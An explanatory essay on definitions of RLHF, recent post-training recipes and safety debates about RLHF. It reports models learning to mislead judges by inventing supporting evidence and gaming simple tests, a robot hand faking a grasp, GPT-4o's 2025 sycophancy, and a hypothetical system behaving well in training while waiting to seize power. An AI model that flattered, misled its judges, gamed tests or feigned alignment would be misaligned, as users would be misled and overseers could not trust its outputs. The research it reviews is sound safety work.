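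DeepSeek used GRPO, which needs no value function. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

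RLVR trains a language model with RL, but nobody judges the outputs and there is no reward model. People still choose the questions and write the tests, much as people designed the scoring rules of the Atari games. RLVR therefore resembles Christiano and colleagues' baseline runs, which trained on the true score, more than their runs that learned from human feedback. It does not count as RLHF under any definition that requires human feedback, and Lambert treats it as a separate type of training alongside preference fine-tuning.

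### How far these methods have replaced PPO on human comparisons

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how developers have trained their models after pretraining:

| Model | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (March 2022) | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | SFT, then repeated rounds of best-of-n selection and PPO |
| Llama 3 (July 2024) | Six rounds of reward model, best-of-n selection, SFT and DPO |
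| Tülu 3 (November 2024) | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | SFT, RL on reasoning, SFT on selected answers, more RL |
| Olmo 3 (December 2025) | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | More than ten specialist models, combined into one |

Llama 3's training still used a reward model, but only to select answers for SFT and DPO. Llama 2 is the last model in the survey with a PPO stage on learned preferences, although according to the survey, companies with unpublished recipes were still using many stages of RLHF in 2024.

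The amount of RL has meanwhile grown. According to RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's textbook, DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1, about 5% of the 2.8 million it had used to pretrain the underlying model. A single experiment on how RL scales can now take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

The training of DeepSeek V4 and several other 2026 models includes a stage called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first train a specialist for each area, such as maths or coding, because when RL covers everything at once, gains in one area eventually reduce performance in another. A single general model then writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each token towards that of the relevant specialist. This minimises KL(π, teacher). RLHF maximises a reward with a KL penalty, which is the same as minimising KL(π, π*), where π* is the ideal policy, so this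 stage resembles RLHF with a specialist in place of π*. However, the stage itself needs no judge, reward model or checker.

Lambert and Timbers list no separate stage for human preferences in any of their 2026 recipes, but developers may still use them. The recipe for GLM-5 ends with "General RL", which could include a reward model trained on comparisons, and the specialists for MiMo Flash v2 came from older kinds of recipe. Anthropic still describes workers who select preferred answers. Published evidence shows that other algorithms have largely displaced PPO in open recipes and that checkers now supply the reward for much reasoning work, but not how many of the remaining preferences come from people.

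### Which loose uses mislead

| Case | Did people judge the outputs? | Was there a reward model? | Was there RL? | Is it a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 runs with a program as judge | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Best-of-n in WebGPT | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| text-davinci-002 | Yes | None mentioned | Not directly | Yes |
| DPO in its original form | Yes | Only implicitly | No | Yes |
| Constitutional AI | For helpfulness only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
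| RLVR | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Calling one of these methods RLHF does harm when people draw conclusions from a component the method lacks. People blamed RL for text-davinci-002's odd behaviour, although its developers had not directly used RL. RLVR does use RL, but calling it RLHF wrongly suggests that people looked at the answers and approved of them. A model trained with RLVR may exploit gaps in the tests, but it had no labellers whose approval it could learn to win through flattery. If an AI system made the comparisons, the name wrongly suggests that the model learned human preferences.

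Calling DPO or best-of-n "RLHF" does little harm when the subject is labellers' preferences. Both use the same comparisons as PPO, so a bias towards long answers can affect all three. Calling the 2017 runs with a program as judge "RLHF experiments" is also harmless when the question is how the algorithm behaves. A paper that calls DPO a reinforcement learning algorithm is unlikely to mislead readers, because it names the method and they can look up how it works.

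## Arguments about RLHF that depend on which meaning is used

Several common arguments about RLHF use evidence from one project to support a conclusion about another. Many come from debates among AI safety researchers in 2022 and 2023, soon after ChatGPT made the subject popular. Much of that debate took place on the online forum LessWrong.

### "A backflip took 900 bits, so teaching human values should be cheap"

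Few people put the argument this baldly, but some do cite the backflip as evidence that RLHF can teach goals nobody can write down. It has three steps:

1. Writing a good reward for a backflip is hard, but people taught a robot to do one with 900 comparisons.
2. Human values are also hard to write down but easy to recognise.
3. So a modest number of comparisons could teach an AI system human values.

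The second step is the weak one because it has to connect evidence about Hopper to a conclusion about something more like a chat assistant. The backflip was easy to judge for two reasons that don't carry over to such a system: a short clip showed everything that mattered, and the judges had chosen the goal themselves.

The people who taught the simulated robot to backflip answered 900 comparisons in less than an hour, or about four seconds each. For WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web, contractors received a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. At that rate, the 16,000 comparisons used to train its reward models took about 2,700 hours. Even in the robot project, 5,500 comparisons were not enough to train an agent to get past the first level of the Atari game Qbert.

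A better defence of the conclusion is that pretraining exposes a language model to a lot of text about what people value, so comparisons may only need to select behaviour it can already produce. This would explain why 5,000 choices were enough to make GPT-2's stories happier. But Hopper had no pretraining, so the backflip doesn't support this defence.

The small amount of feedback can also be seen as a danger. In the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader points out that a model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of data, but learns its new objective from a few biased raters. The reader therefore thinks that learning the objective is much more likely to go wrong.

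The 900 comparisons did support a narrower claim, that training AI on human judgements could be practical. Christiano writes that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He considered answering them with feedback from a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more persuasive.

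Needing fewer judgements is still useful. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris writes that if a few thousand judgements were enough, a developer could get them all from a small team of its best labellers, which would be impossible with millions. But he doesn't think this would be enough for safety, because even the best labellers may be unable to tell whether an action is good.

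### "RLHF fails where people cannot judge the output"

RLHF trains a system to do what people approve of. If they can't tell good work from bad, their approval won't favour good work. This is the basis of the argument that RLHF can't make AI systems safe once their work is too complicated for people to judge.

Shlegeris distinguishes between judges who don't know whether an action is good and judges who are wrong about it. People watching confusing clips of Qbert often didn't know, so their answers taught the system little. People judging the robot hand wrongly thought it was holding an object, so their answers taught it to keep giving that impression. The language projects had similar trouble. Labellers chose summaries copied from the source text in 2019 and replies with broken web links in 2022.

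The argument therefore holds under all three meanings when people judge without help. Shlegeris says that training a very powerful AI system on such unaided feedback alone would be hardly trying to make it safe. He thinks it would probably go badly, but also that few alignment researchers seriously propose it.

An argument about the narrow method behind ChatGPT changes the meaning of RLHF if its conclusion covers every method that trains a system on evaluations of its behaviour. The AI safety researcher known as Davidad has suggested the name "vanilla" RLHF plan for the narrow method and "broadly construed" RLHF for the use of such training as one part of a larger scheme. Shlegeris also uses the broad sense, in which the judge may be a person, a person with AI help or something else, though he says he doesn't much care about the terminology.

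A broader scheme can use AI systems to help people judge, as the book project did with section summaries and WebGPT did with quotations. Researchers have proposed more ambitious versions. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which made the better case. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next, more capable system. Christiano thinks both could work for AI somewhat beyond human ability, and both need what RLHF provides, a reward learned from judgements that take a lot of effort to make.

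How well this answers the argument depends on how good the help is. Critics of debate object that it also rewards whatever people find convincing. Progress has also been slower than Christiano hoped. He expected debate and methods that split up a task to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but later said he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

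Better judgement also does not address another of Shlegeris's concerns, that a system could behave well throughout training because it was waiting for an opportunity to seize power. Even perfect feedback would then reward everything it did. Shlegeris agrees that training on evaluations selects for systems that look safe, but knows of no convincing alternative that would be competitive.

The broad meaning also creates problems for RLHF's defenders. Shlegeris says that a technique this general is not an alignment plan, and compares it to backpropagation, the standard calculation for adjusting neural networks, which will probably also be part of any plan. And even if a scheme with AI assistance succeeded, that would not show that ordinary chatbot training is safe.

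### "RLHF is only ordinary RL, so it was no advance"

This argument is about outer alignment, the problem of making the objective rewarded in training match what the designers want. The robot that clears a table by sweeping the plates onto the floor is an example of an outer alignment failure. Inner alignment is the separate problem of making sure the trained system pursues the objective it was rewarded for.

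On LessWrong, critics of RLHF argued roughly as follows:

1. RLHF is RL in which the reward comes from human approval.
2. Rewarding a machine with human approval is one of the oldest ideas in the field, and a standard example of how outer alignment can fail.
3. So RLHF made no progress on outer alignment.

One critic compared RLHF to training an animal with food, and to giving a person a button that rewards the machine. Having the button doesn't answer the hard question of when to press it. Years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued similarly against a proposal to train AI on human smiles, because a powerful enough system might satisfy that objective by filling the universe with smiling faces.

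The first two steps are largely right, since TAMER and other projects had used human feedback before 2017. But the conclusion shifts from the general idea of rewarding by approval to the three projects' method, in which a reward model stands in for the human judge. The reward model made human approval practical for systems that need far more practice than anyone could watch.

Defenders of RLHF on LessWrong proposed judging progress by a different test: how hard a system can optimise a reward before the results go wrong. RLHF was an advance by that standard, because the learned reward in the 2020 summarisation project could be optimised further than ROUGE before the summaries got worse. But they did eventually get worse, so the critics were also right that RLHF had not removed the underlying problem.

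The people in this dispute also had different kinds of rater in mind. One critic described RLHF as paying online workers to think about each case for a few seconds. A researcher who had worked on WebGPT objected, citing the project's manual and the ten minutes raters spent on each comparison. The researcher estimated that collecting data more carefully than the critic described took about a third of the project's effort, or two thirds counting the work on quotations. The critic conceded that "minutes" was right, but still thought the raters knew too little about what they were judging.

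A few seconds was about right for the robot project but more than a hundred times too short for WebGPT. We can't tell from either figure how strongly an AI system can optimise against its reward before people need a better method. One defender of RLHF thought the main disagreement was whether an improved version could withstand enough optimisation to automate most alignment research.

### "RLHF research helped safety" and "it mainly made products sell"

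Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023) defends his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He argues that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems. Before anyone had built RLHF, warnings about where it would eventually fail were speculative and persuaded few people. Working systems let researchers test those warnings and gave them practice implementing theoretical ideas.

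Some critics say RLHF made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano replies that imitation worked nearly as well for products at the time, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thinks holding back useful methods would have made people underestimate AI for longer and made later progress more abrupt. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

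In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable.

Christiano gave most of the credit to the chat format, easy access and the public's surprise at how far language models had come. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had much the same effect.

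Their numbers turned out to be closer than they first appeared. Habryka was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for the year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought ChatGPT had brought it forward by eight to sixteen weeks. All of these figures are guesses, and they estimate the effect of ChatGPT, only part of which is due to RLHF.

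Comparing similar models with and without RLHF gives some evidence about that part. Christiano saw only modest differences between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained on highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which it trained with PPO. Another commenter, who used OpenAI's models most days, noticed a bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. These are impressions, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two later models.

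Habryka's counterexample was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known for hostile replies in early 2023. He called it "economically unviable", relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

Another comment suggests that both sides could be partly right, because RLHF may do little to improve good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones. Bad answers often determine whether a company can release a product, so comparisons of typical answers could understate RLHF's commercial value.

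The two sides also had different projects in mind. Christiano was defending the robot and summarisation work, and he left OpenAI nearly two years before it released ChatGPT. Habryka's evidence came from ChatGPT. Someone can consistently believe that using RLHF to teach a simulated robot to backflip had almost no commercial effect and that using it to train ChatGPT had an enormous one. The disagreement is about whether the early research made the later product arrive sooner.

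Christiano's own history partly supports the critics on this point. He writes that the 2020 summarisation project refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and that team members then began applying it to them, which led to InstructGPT. But he expects that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believes built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without this work. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have been talked out of developing it.

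Another critic argued that if RLHF was inevitable, working on it early can't have helped safety either. Christiano replied that most research mainly makes things happen sooner. Any harm from the early work also comes from making things happen sooner, so the benefits and harms have to be weighed against each other. He thinks the early work did more good than harm because it let safety researchers get started while RLHF had little commercial importance.

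Shlegeris judges the value of the first papers separately from the harm of RLHF work as a whole. He thinks the papers had some value. But he finds it quite plausible that RLHF, most obviously through ChatGPT, noticeably sped up the arrival of human-level AI, and he isn't sure whether the overall effect was harmful.

### Pleasing the judge instead of doing the task

People approved of the robot hand's behaviour and the copied summaries, though neither was what the researchers wanted. In chat models, the best-known failure of this kind is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. With sycophancy, unlike over-optimisation, people's approval can rise along with the reward model's score.

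*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training could make a model better at convincing people without making it right more often. It used language models with 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. The models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, and they also wrote computer programs. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

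After training with PPO, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved of their work more often. The last column shows how much more often people accepted an output when it was wrong:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Rise in wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 24.1 points |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 23.5 points |
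| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

The models learned to invent or select supporting evidence for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that the students wrote. The reward for programs came from two automatic tests chosen to resemble how people check code, so the programming part of the experiment was not RLHF under definitions that require human feedback.

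In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examine the story questions and report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story. The original paper's lead author told them that the limited information was deliberate, but the paper does not mention it.

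Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used general chat preferences, this time with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not hire people to judge the results. Even so, the original experiment is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, though it does show what can happen when the reward model's input leaves out necessary information.

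OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the number of people using ChatGPT each week as about 500 million.

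The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, not the result of an experiment that isolated the cause.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Results on the usual tests looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. Users' approval is a poor check for sycophancy because a sycophantic model has learned to please them.

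Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a preference among judges can turn into a stronger tendency in the model. They start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over answers that correct the user. After ideal training, the probability of agreeing changes by

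p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀

If every agreeing answer scores half a point higher than every correction, and β is 0.5, then m₁ is 2.72 times m₀. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training will agree 54% of the time afterwards, while one that agreed 1% of the time will rise to only 2.7%. Training therefore increases sycophancy most, in percentage points, when the original model often gave both kinds of answer.

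The gap in reward comes from the judges. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of judges preferring them is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore get a lower average reward even when judges usually prefer them. If judges prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative, because the strong preference for one very good correction outweighs nine slight preferences for agreement.

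Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all the responses with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

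They then used best-of-n sampling to select more strongly for high reward. Choosing from more samples made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT version. These results link the reward to the behaviour much more directly than a before-and-after comparison. However, the researchers had instructed the model to write the 128 scored responses, so these may differ from what it would normally write.

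Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. In the example above, the penalty is half a point, which exactly cancels the lead. They have not tested the penalty in training, and applying it would require a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a false belief.

Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, and may not be the main one. Yang (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy on three benchmarks at each major training stage of three open models. It was usually well established by the end of pretraining and SFT. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine model-benchmark pairs, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' results, since under their formula training can also reduce sycophancy, and the reward favoured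 correction on most of their questions.

The robot hand and the story questions had a similar problem. The hand's judges couldn't see depth and the reward model didn't have access to the story, so in both cases something that looked right could earn as much reward as something that was right, even without any intention to deceive. Better information helped in both cases, through white lines in the simulated scene and access to the full text of the stories.

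The comparison works less well for sycophancy. The people judging the hand wanted it to hold the object and would have changed their answers if they had seen the scene from the side. A user who gives a thumbs-up to flattery may fully understand the answer and like it. A user who holds a false belief may see the correction and reject it. More information about the model's answer does not fix either problem.

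It may therefore matter whether the judge is also the user. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. If they are right, the thumbs-up button carries a greater risk of sycophancy than InstructGPT's arrangement, in which labellers mostly judged answers to customers' prompts. Anthropic's workers in 2022 judged replies in their own conversations, which is closer to how the button works.

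The hand also had no tendency to create illusions before training, while Yang's results suggest that language models often tend to agree even before preference training. People may also be worse off when a chat model pleases them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair their relationships.
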